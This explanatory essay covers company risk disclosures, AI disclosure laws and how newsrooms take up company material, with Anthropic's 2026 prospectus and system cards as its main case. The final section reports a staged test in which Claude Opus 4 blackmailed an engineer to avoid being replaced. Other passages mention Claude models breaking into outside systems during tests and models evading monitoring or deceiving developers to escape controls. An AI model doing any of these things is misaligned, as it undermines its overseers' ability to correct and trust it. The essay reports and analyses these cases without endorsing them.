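A company can even be sued over a warning. Facebook told investors in its 2016 annual report that improper access to users' data could hurt its business. By then it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, because investors could have taken the warning to mean that no such access had happened yet. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

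### Whether required warnings inform investors

The SEC extended the risk factor requirement from share offerings to annual reports in 2005, which gave researchers thousands of sections to compare. They found that the sections were more informative than people usually expect of legal boilerplate.

In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and four colleagues studied the first few years of the new rule. They counted risk-related words and sorted them into five types, including financial, tax and legal risk. Companies that faced more risk, by measures from before the report came out, wrote more about it and gave more space to the types they were most exposed to. Share prices and volatility reflected the sections' contents, so investors seemed to be using them or learning the same things elsewhere.

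In *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (2013), Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu counted the sentences containing words such as "may", "could" or "uncertain" in more than 28,000 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2007, and measured how the counts changed from year to year. When a company's count rose, its share price fluctuated more after the filing, its shares traded more, and analysts' forecast revisions varied more. The warnings seem to have made investors more worried about risk, not more certain about the company. The effects were weaker for changes that set a company apart from its industry, which Kravet and Muslu took as support for the complaint that much of what individual companies write is boilerplate.

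Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured boilerplate more directly in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016). They used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money in each risk-factor section, then divided the total by the section's length. "Walmart bought 23% of our output in 2010" contains three such details, while "We depend on a few large customers" contains none. In almost 15,000 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011, investors reacted more strongly to the more specific sections, and analysts were better at assessing the risks of the companies that wrote them.

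Lawsuits may explain some of the good results. *Carrot or Stick?* (Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard, 2016) compares companies' risk sections before and after they became mandatory in 2005. While the sections were voluntary, companies with a higher risk of being sued listed more dangers, updated the text more often and wrote more readably than other companies. After 2005 the other companies caught up, and the high-risk companies' sections were no longer especially informative about how risky those companies were. Once every company has to warn, investors can no longer infer anything from a company's choice to do so.

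The same thing may be happening with AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks. They paid growing attention to dangers to society, such as fraud and cyberattacks, but many passages were generic or didn't explain how the company was responding. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so the study can't show how well a developer would describe its own models. Until recently, the best-known independent developers of large models weren't listed and didn't file these reports.

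### One company under two regimes

The cover of Anthropic's prospectus directs investors to the risk factors starting on page 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these fill 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic. But much of the length comes from how lawyers now write these documents. In the chart that accompanies Mills' article, the quantum computing company Quantinuum comes second with 50,400 words to Anthropic's 69,800, although nobody expects quantum computers to act against their owners.

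Only a small part of the risk factors section in Anthropic's S-1 is about dangerous AI. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, counts nine risk factors on safety. Six of them concern the AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behavior and AI that improves itself. The rest of the section covers topics such as competition, staff, regulation and the company's unusual ownership structure.

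Anthropic had covered the same dangers in its system cards and Risk Reports, but it wrote about them differently:

| Subject | System cards and Risk Reports | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behavior | A rating, "low" in August 2026, supported by eight numbered claims | A warning that AI systems could cause harm "independently and at scale" |
| Limits of the tests | A list of ways the assessment might be wrong, including that models recognize tests more often than staff think | A warning that the ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
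| Safeguards | Success rates for particular attacks on particular models | An admission that safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A danger with its own threshold | A danger, but also something Anthropic says it needs in order to compete |

Some of the prospectus is blunter than a system card. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. The company also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". After the Facebook case, a lawyer would want that sentence to include "have been". System card readers can find the same information in the test results, but they have to interpret it themselves.

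Anthropic's S-1 filing also lists risks to the company itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that an AI catastrophe could be too expensive for any insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, to cover. The company told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could damage its reputation however the courts rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes its concern that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". These warnings help a reader understand the pressures on the people who decide whether to release a model, though they don't describe how the model behaves.

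Anthropic was less direct about the largest danger, writing that "concerns have been raised", by people inside and outside the company, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It did not say in that sentence whether it shares the concerns or how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. Nolan notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company discussed existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tried to sound like a normal business.

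Nolan, by contrast, called the warnings perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company about to sell shares. The two assessments are compatible, because Nolan compared the prospectus with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz compared it with Anthropic's earlier statements. An investor who had never read a system card would learn a lot from the prospectus, but someone who had read them all might conclude that the company had become less worried.

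The prospectus is weakest on reasoning, because a bare warning that models might misbehave gives critics no argument to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains dozens of pages of argument about misalignment, with each step set out separately so that readers can attack it. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's monitoring. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out how much depends on this claim. Several later claims treat a lack of observed misbehavior as evidence that there is little of it, which works only if a model couldn't have hidden it. Critics can find this weak point because Anthropic wrote the argument down.

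Yet the prospectus was more current on at least one subject. According to a news report carried by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic wrote in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, so its models didn't meet its threshold for AI-driven research. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further progress. On November 2 it amended the prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that the company had added to the risk factors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its filing telling investors that it had met the threshold came eight days later.

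A court applying section 11 asks whether the registration statement was accurate on the day it took effect, so a company that learns something important before then has a strong reason to add it. The timing of Anthropic's third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, is consistent with that incentive, since it is dated November 17, the day before the registration took effect. Anthropic also corrects its system cards, but no comparable deadline forces it to recheck every judgment in an old card.

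Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. Investors suing under section 11 can't recover more than the offering price, and the company can reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for reasons other than the misstatement, but even a small fraction of $81 billion would be far more than any fine for a misleading system card. *The State of AI*, a small online publication, argues that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for years with little consequence, but could be held liable for what it said in a prospectus.

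Not every sentence in the section is informative, however. A vague warning protects a company from lawsuits about as well as a precise one, sometimes better, and most of the safety warnings that reporters quoted contain no names, dates or numbers. They would score close to zero on Hope and colleagues' measure. Anthropic's account of four Claude models breaking into outside systems would score higher because it describes actual events. It also gave anyone who distrusted the company the best basis for further questions.

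Other people also check parts of a prospectus. Auditors examine the annual accounts but not the risk factors, and the quarterly figures that Rijo describes were unaudited. SEC staff read the draft and send the company questions, then publish the correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that is mid-December 2026 at the earliest, when outsiders may learn whether the staff asked about the safety warnings. Outsiders can also look at other companies' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, counted 999 filings between January 1 and July 17, 2026 that named Anthropic, a period when the company hadn't yet published any of its own.

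### Investors and everyone else

Chakravorti complained that the section treats harms to other people only as possible costs to the company. The wording that Ortutay quotes supports him, since it doesn't mention the people who might be harmed. Anthropic warned that if its models develop too quickly for its safety measures, the result could be safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business".

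Securities lawyers can easily reply that lawmakers require prospectuses to help people decide whether to buy shares, and that a fact belongs in one if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A chapter on harms that will never cost the company anything would lengthen a 240,000-word document and make it harder for investors to find what they need. Chakravorti largely accepts this. He writes that the modern prospectus developed after the railway manias to tell investors what could go wrong for them, and that Anthropic does this with unusual zeal in its own.

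He therefore proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which Anthropic would have to report what has worked in keeping people in charge of AI, including who checks its output and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The people he says the prospectus overlooks include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor who relied on software and whose skills then declined. Neither case involved Claude, so it would be unfair to expect Anthropic to answer for them, but they show the kind of harm that a company selling a widely used product could report.

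Anthropic also has a legal duty that most companies don't. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has done this. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts but not the results. If he is right, the company could start on his second document without waiting for a new law.

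A harm can fall outside a company's prospectus, system cards and safety frameworks, even though the last two should in theory cover what the prospectus leaves out. Suppose relying on AI makes thousands of doctors slightly worse at reading scans. This isn't a catastrophe under California's definition, since no single incident kills more than 50 people. It may not matter to investors either, unless patients can sue the developer. The company then has no legal reason to mention the harm in any of these documents, so someone outside has to think to ask about it.

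### What AI disclosure laws require

Lawmakers have begun to set rules for AI companies' public statements. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The table compares the two state laws with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice.

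| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Deadline for telling officials about a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
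| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 goes furthest in regulating what a company tells the public. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's frontier models. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine them for failing to follow one. A company has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This is more lenient than section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes a company liable for honest mistakes too.

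New York's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. The EU relies more on what companies tell officials. It can fine a developer that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can demand access to a model and evaluate it.

Companies that have signed the EU Code's safety chapter must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. SB 53 only requires large developers to report how far they used outside evaluators, so they can comply without using any. A 2024 California bill would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers. That may be its best check on statements about internal tests, because employees can know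 that a statement is false when nobody outside does.

### What stays confidential

A California developer can black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public-records requests. European officials also must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information.

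Anthropic was already making cuts of this kind. In its Risk Report on Mythos Preview, it said it had removed text that could help people misuse the model, as well as commercially sensitive text when it didn't think the public benefit justified publishing it. An internal team whose job was to challenge the report received the full version. Both reasons for cutting text are reasonable, but the company judges the public benefit itself, and readers who can't see the missing text can't check that judgment.

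Keeping incidents secret is harder to justify, but the law may not require companies to report them. SB 53's main definitions of a critical safety incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins that Anthropic described to investors happened during tests, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so they probably didn't meet any of these definitions. Securities law gave Anthropic a clearer reason to describe them than SB 53 did, even though SB 53 was written specifically for AI.

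### Fines and the first complaint

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by the figures Rijo reports, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would hardly deter it if money were the only concern, especially since the state can't catch every violation. The EU's fines can be much larger. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, according to Huxiu, and 3% of that is around $138 million. Its 2026 revenue will be so much higher that a similar violation could cost it more than $1 billion in 2027.

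Besides costing money, a lawsuit by the state would put a company's internal documents in front of a judge, and customers and employees would read about it. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors can also sue over a false statement in a system card, or anywhere else, if it was reckless or meant to deceive and they lost money because of it. A company that hid a dangerous test result in a card could face such a claim when the result came out. But courts usually dismiss complaints about general boasts, which gives companies another reason to write "we take safety seriously" and leave out specific numbers.

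The complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 also depended on vague wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra protection against misbehavior for any model with "high" ability in cyberattacks, and that the company had released this one without it. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement to apply only when a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it didn't think this model could. A court would have to decide what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it.

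As of early December 2026, neither California nor the EU seems to have announced a fine against a developer under these rules. The EU has had the power to impose fines for only four months. In California, only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a watchdog that finds a violation can publish it and complain but can't sue. The public also knows little about how many incidents companies have reported. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the details of these incidents so that readers can't identify the companies.

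## How newsrooms use material supplied by companies

Few people read system cards or prospectuses. Most people learn about them from reporters who have a few hours to write the story and who have the company's announcement, charts and quotations from the start. Researchers have measured how much of this material ends up in the news, mostly in coverage of health, finance and politics, and more recently of AI.

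### Why supplied material gets used

The term "information subsidy" comes from the communication scholar Oscar Gandy. In *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), he argued that supplied material appeals to newsrooms because the company pays for research and writing that they would otherwise have to fund themselves.

Suppose a reporter works 40 hours a week. An original investigation takes 20 hours, and a story written from a company's announcement takes 4. If the editor wants two stories a week, the reporter can investigate both. If the editor wants six, the reporter has time to investigate only one and must write the other five from announcements. At ten stories a week, the reporter has to write all of them from announcements.

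Nobody in this example has lied or taken a bribe, and all ten stories may be accurate. The public also gets more news, because without the announcements the reporter could finish only two stories a week. But companies chose the subjects of the stories that came from their announcements. A long system card might therefore help a reporter with plenty of time investigate further, but replace investigation for a reporter with another story due that evening.

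*The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, found that the number of journalists on national papers had barely changed in twenty years, but each journalist was producing about three times as much copy. Reporters at the Press Association, the main British news agency, described writing up to ten stories a day.

### How much British news came ready-made

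Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, traced the origins of domestic news stories from two weeks in spring 2006, covering 2,207 in five national newspapers and 402 on radio and television. They chose respected outlets, where they expected to find the least recycled material. For each story, they looked for matching press releases, agency reports and earlier articles.

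| Source of the story | Newspapers | Radio and television |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or mainly publicity material | 19% | 17% |
| Wholly or mainly news agencies or other media | 49% | 27% |
| Wholly or mainly ready-made material of either kind | 60% | 34% |
| At least some publicity material | 41% | 52% |
| No ready-made material found | 12% | 18% |

The 60% figure is a poor measure of companies' influence, because news agencies employ journalists too. The 19% figure is a better measure, though some of that material came from the police, hospitals and government departments. Businesses supplied 38% of the publicity material in newspapers, compared with 11% for charities and campaign groups.

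However, news agencies also pass on publicity material. Among the stories that seemed to come entirely from such material, 47% closely matched an agency's report, so a newspaper may have thought it was using another journalist's work. The researchers counted only publicity they could trace. One publicist told them he rarely bothered with press releases and instead gave selected remarks to particular journalists, which would leave no document to find.

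Lewis and colleagues also found that about 87% of the stories relied on one main source. Newspapers visibly tried to verify that source or put it in context in only half of these cases, and did so thoroughly in fewer than one in five. Some reporters may have made calls that don't appear in the article, so these figures could understate how much they checked.

Newsrooms do throw away most of the publicity material they receive. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* tracked the material that reached an Indianapolis television station over four weeks in 1987. The station kept less than a quarter of it at the first selection, and editors kept material from businesses and government least often. This is consistent with the British figures. If a station receives 100 press releases and uses 20 of them for 20 of its 30 stories, it has rejected 80% of the releases but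 still taken two thirds of its stories from them.

### When the press release exaggerates

Health research is a useful comparison for system cards. Scientists publish a long technical paper, a press office writes a short release about it, and most reporters start from the release. Researchers can compare the paper, the release and the news story to see where an error began.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same research, with the scientific papers. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for example by claiming that wine causes a disease when the paper reported only that drinkers had it more often.

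| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behavior | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Findings in animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some of the exaggeration, but much of it was already in the universities' press releases, which scientists normally approve. Exaggerating also brought the universities little obvious benefit. About 57% of the releases with an exaggerated causal claim got news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, and chance could easily explain the difference.

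These are still correlations. An exciting paper might independently tempt both the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested for a causal effect in a randomized trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Before each release went out, they randomly assigned it to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For the second, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only an irrelevant change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could accept or reject the suggestions. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news stories.

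The randomized comparison found only small differences. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories from the groups with suggested claims and 52% of the other stories. Stories included a statement about cause and effect 15% of the time when the researchers had suggested one and 10% of the time when they hadn't. That difference could be due to chance.

The differences were much larger when Adams and colleagues ignored the random groups and compared releases by their final content. When a release included a statement about cause and effect, 20% of the stories did too, compared with fewer than 1% when it didn't. But this comparison has the same weakness as the 2014 study, because press offices that write careful releases may also differ in other ways.

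The two results are more consistent than they seem. Many press offices had already become more cautious, so about 17% of releases in the comparison groups contained such a statement, compared with about 40% in the groups where the researchers suggested one. The trial therefore changed only about 23% of releases. If including a statement in the release leads a fifth of stories to carry it, that should change about 5% of stories, which is roughly what the trial found. This doesn't prove that the releases caused the difference, but the randomized result would have been small even if they did.

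Caution didn't seem to reduce coverage. Of the releases with suggested claims, 55% got coverage, the same share as the rest. Press offices may have been learning this already. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, researchers found that the share of releases overstating a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the 2014 study was widely publicized, though they warned that the fall might have other explanations.

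If technology reporters behave like health reporters, a warning that appears only deep in a system card will rarely reach the public. Putting it in the launch announcement would help, but most stories might still leave it out, as four out of five did in the health trial. An AI company also has a stronger commercial interest than a university in how readers see its product, so it may be less willing to add the warning.

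### Publicity and share prices

Finance researchers can measure some effects of publicity in dollars. Ahern and Sosyura's *Do Firms Manipulate Their Stock Prices?* (2012) summarizes their research, later published as *Who Writes the News?* (2014), on companies that paid for takeovers with their own shares. Such a company benefits if its share price is high when the two sides agree how many shares it will pay. If it owes $100 million, it must give up 5 million shares at $20 each, but only about 4.76 million if favorable news lifts the price to $21 for a few weeks.

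When a company pays for a takeover with its own shares, the two sides may fix the number of shares during negotiations or let it depend on the share price at a later date. Buyers in the two kinds of deal are otherwise similar, but they benefit from good publicity at different times. Using more than 600,000 news articles, Ahern and Sosyura found that buyers in the first kind of deal issued more good news and held back bad news during negotiations. Their share prices rose by about 5% while the number of shares was being decided, then fell back when they announced the takeover. The terms were settled by then, so the temporary rise had a lasting effect on who gained from the deal.

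Publicists can influence coverage without changing what a company announces. Solomon (2012), in *Selective Publicity and Stock Prices*, studied companies that hired investor relations firms, which promote a company to investors and the financial press. These firms won more coverage for their clients' press releases with good news than for those with bad news, and the clients' share prices rose more on announcements. But when the clients reported earnings, which reporters cover anyway, their shares did worse than other companies', apparently because investors had come to expect too much. IR Magazine adds that clients were slightly more likely to have to correct their published earnings later, so they may differ from other companies in more than their publicity.

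Some investors seem to recognize when companies use the tactic of releasing good news shortly before bad news, according to research by the accounting professor Min Shen, described in George Mason University's *'Nothing to see here'* (2025). A theoretical paper, *A theory of financial media* (2021), suggests that journalists can help investors. In its model, reporters choose which announcements to cover and favor bad news, which companies have manipulated less. Companies manipulate their announcements more because they want coverage, but share prices still reflect the truth better than they would without reporters.

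An AI company launching a model may also need good publicity for only a short time. If most customers choose a model in its first few weeks, a correction to the system card a month later will come too late for many of them.

### Choosing the topic and choosing the meaning

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw looked for agenda-setting during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention each issue got in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied most of the town's political news.

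Voters' ranking of the issues was almost identical to the ranking in the news, with a correlation of 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones (1 is a perfect match). Voters' priorities also usually matched the news as a whole better than the news about the party they preferred, which suggests that they weren't just following their own candidate.

But the correlation compares a few broad issues, such as foreign policy and law and order, so it is much weaker evidence than a correlation across 100 individual voters would be. It also can't show whether the news influenced voters. Editors may have covered what their readers already cared about, or editors and readers may both have been responding to the same events. The Vietnam War would have worried many voters however newspapers covered it. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their figures didn't prove the media set the agenda.

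Later experiments provided better evidence. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) had people watch edited news broadcasts for a week. Those who saw extra stories about a problem, such as weak national defense, usually came to consider it more important. For a 2017 study, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. Social media posts about those subjects rose by about a fifth on the first day.

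In 2003, Craig Carroll and McCombs applied the idea to companies. They proposed that more coverage makes a company better known, and that people come to define it by the qualities the news mentions most. Favorable coverage of a quality should improve people's opinion of the company. They also expected a company's own publicity to influence which qualities reporters mention. The paper had no new data and left these proposals for other researchers to test. For an AI company, the proposals imply that frequent stories about its safety tests could make people associate it with safety, even if the test results are bad.

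This goes beyond the choice of topic. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) explains that the field moved from studying which issues the news emphasizes to studying which features of an issue it emphasizes, which brought it closer to research on framing.

A source can choose a story's topic without controlling how journalists interpret it. Lewis and colleagues give an example from 2006, when the online lender Easymoney promoted its new mortgages by paying for research that claimed young people were becoming more impatient. Newspapers mostly repeated the claim. BBC radio's *Today* program put the owner of the "Easy" brand on air with a psychologist, who criticized both the findings and the use of hasty research for publicity. Easymoney still got several minutes on national radio about a subject it had invented. The Daily Mail went further when it turned a dull government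 release about guidelines for school nurses into a hostile front-page story about birth control.

A reporter may conclude from a system card that a model is more dangerous than the company admits, but the reporter is still writing about a danger the company chose to test.

### What studies of AI coverage found

Before chatbots became popular, companies prompted much of the AI news in Britain. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes a 2018 study by his own organization, the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which found that nearly 60% of articles concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. About 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Researchers in Canada similarly found few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies found that most described largely positive coverage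 with an emphasis on economics.

Many people in the industry had the opposite impression and complained to Nielsen about relentlessly negative stories and "killer robots". He accepts that such stories exist but concludes that they were not typical. However, most of his evidence predates the boom in generative AI, and early research found that British headlines about the new systems alternated between great promise and imminent danger.

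More recent studies have looked at which harms the news covers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found that 16,312 of them, or 38%, mentioned at least one negative effect. An article could mention several:

| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
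|---|---|
| Social, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including mental health and overreliance | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, including abuse material and weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, so journalists had clearly not copied their list of dangers from those frameworks. But the articles end in October 2024, before companies published the longest system cards. They also cover nearly three years of news of all kinds, and a company might have much more influence in the week it releases a model.

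The percentages are approximate. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the articles and reported only the six of twelve types of harm on which it agreed well enough with human readers. They couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls, so they may have missed some of the most specialized reporting.

These figures also do not refute the older finding that industry leads the coverage. A story about a new chatbot may begin with the company's announcement and end with a union's warning about jobs. The Reuters Institute would count it as industry-led, and Allaham and colleagues would count it as mentioning a harm.

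A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers six countries in more detail. In the United States, misuse of AI appeared in 43% of right-leaning outlets' articles about AI harms and 36% of left-leaning outlets'. But the right-leaning outlets worried about governments using AI against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones worried about AI spreading extremism and false claims of voter fraud.

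The category covering overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions got the least attention of the seven in that study, appearing in about 9% of the articles. Chakravorti found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned overreliance only once. A reporter who looked for neglected subjects by comparing company documents with existing news could easily miss this one, because both rarely mention it.

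Reporters may also drop a subject after the launch. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that reporters rarely return to ask whether a product worked or whom it helped, because another product has already appeared. The researcher Felix Simon thinks they still accept developers' claims too readily. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but Gandy would have given the same explanation as Porto. Companies give reporters material for a story when they launch a product but not when it quietly fails.

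Specialist reporters should be harder for companies to steer. In *Rumor Has It*, a study of merger rumors, Ahern and Sosyura found that a journalist's experience, specialized education and knowledge of the industry predicted whether a story was accurate. A reporter who has read several system cards can notice a missing test or a convenient comparison that a general reporter covering a launch for the first time would probably overlook.

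### Investigations, and who pays for them

Reporters have also found harms by investigating questions they chose themselves, without help from the companies responsible. In 2016, the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that courts used to predict whether defendants would commit more crimes. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, then checked court records to see who was charged again within two years. Among those who weren't, the software had wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer disputed the analysis, and researchers have since argued about which measure of fairness is right.

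Allaham and colleagues cite this investigation and the reporting on the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities' algorithms helped to wrongly label parents as fraudsters. They argue that journalists can uncover harms a company would rather not discuss, because journalists don't work for the company and can talk to the people affected. Many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, come from newspaper articles. Newspapers also reported on ChatGPT users' delusions before OpenAI published its own estimates.

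Investigations like these take time, which costs money. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms and pays them to cover AI. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that Tarbell has supported reporting at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News. The center's funders include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that is also concerned about severe AI risks.

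In late 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI didn't dispute the reporting, but it complained privately to NBC that the fellowship had received funding from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

Tarbell says it never directs its fellows' assignments or conclusions, and people at several of the newsrooms told Tani that the fellows answer only to their own editors. He found that the fellows had produced scoops, including stories critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI and some positive about AI. Even so, he thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an organization with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, briefly had a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

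This funding is also a subsidy, but it pays for a reporter's hours instead of supplying a finished story. In the earlier example, an extra 40 hours a week would allow two more investigations, and the reporter would choose what to investigate. The funder has less control than a company that writes an announcement, though it still influences how much attention AI gets compared with other subjects. A fellowship about "increasingly advanced AI" may also attract applicants who already worry about it.

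The Future of Life Institute also supplies reporters with material more directly, through its AI Safety Index. The index's letter grades fit easily into a headline. Reporters can use its indicators as a second set of questions alongside the company's, though the indicators reflect the institute's own concerns.

AI companies also have financial ties to newsrooms. In 2024, OpenAI signed content deals with Time and with Vox Media, the parent company of The Verge. Both have also hosted Tarbell fellows. The deals don't give OpenAI a say in coverage, but editors at either outlet now have reasons to keep both OpenAI and its critics happy.

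## What the press took from system cards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with a system card of about 120 pages. By the next day, British and American news organizations were reporting that the model would resort to blackmail. The card describes the test behind these stories in less than a page, so readers can easily compare Anthropic's account with the news coverage.

### The test and its conditions

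Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic found that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

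The model did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic didn't give a figure for that case.

Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

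The 84% figure and the word "rare" are consistent. The percentage is how often the model attempted blackmail once Anthropic had put it in this position, which an ordinary user would hardly ever do. If this situation came up in one conversation in a million, the model would attempt blackmail in fewer than one in a million. But a reader who sees only the percentage will get a very different impression from one who sees only "rare".

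### Nine articles about the card

Most headlines did not mention that the blackmail took place in a staged test. Examples are the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*. Shibu's headline in Entrepreneur, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025), turned the result into a prediction about the reader. An exception was Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), the shortest of the nine articles.

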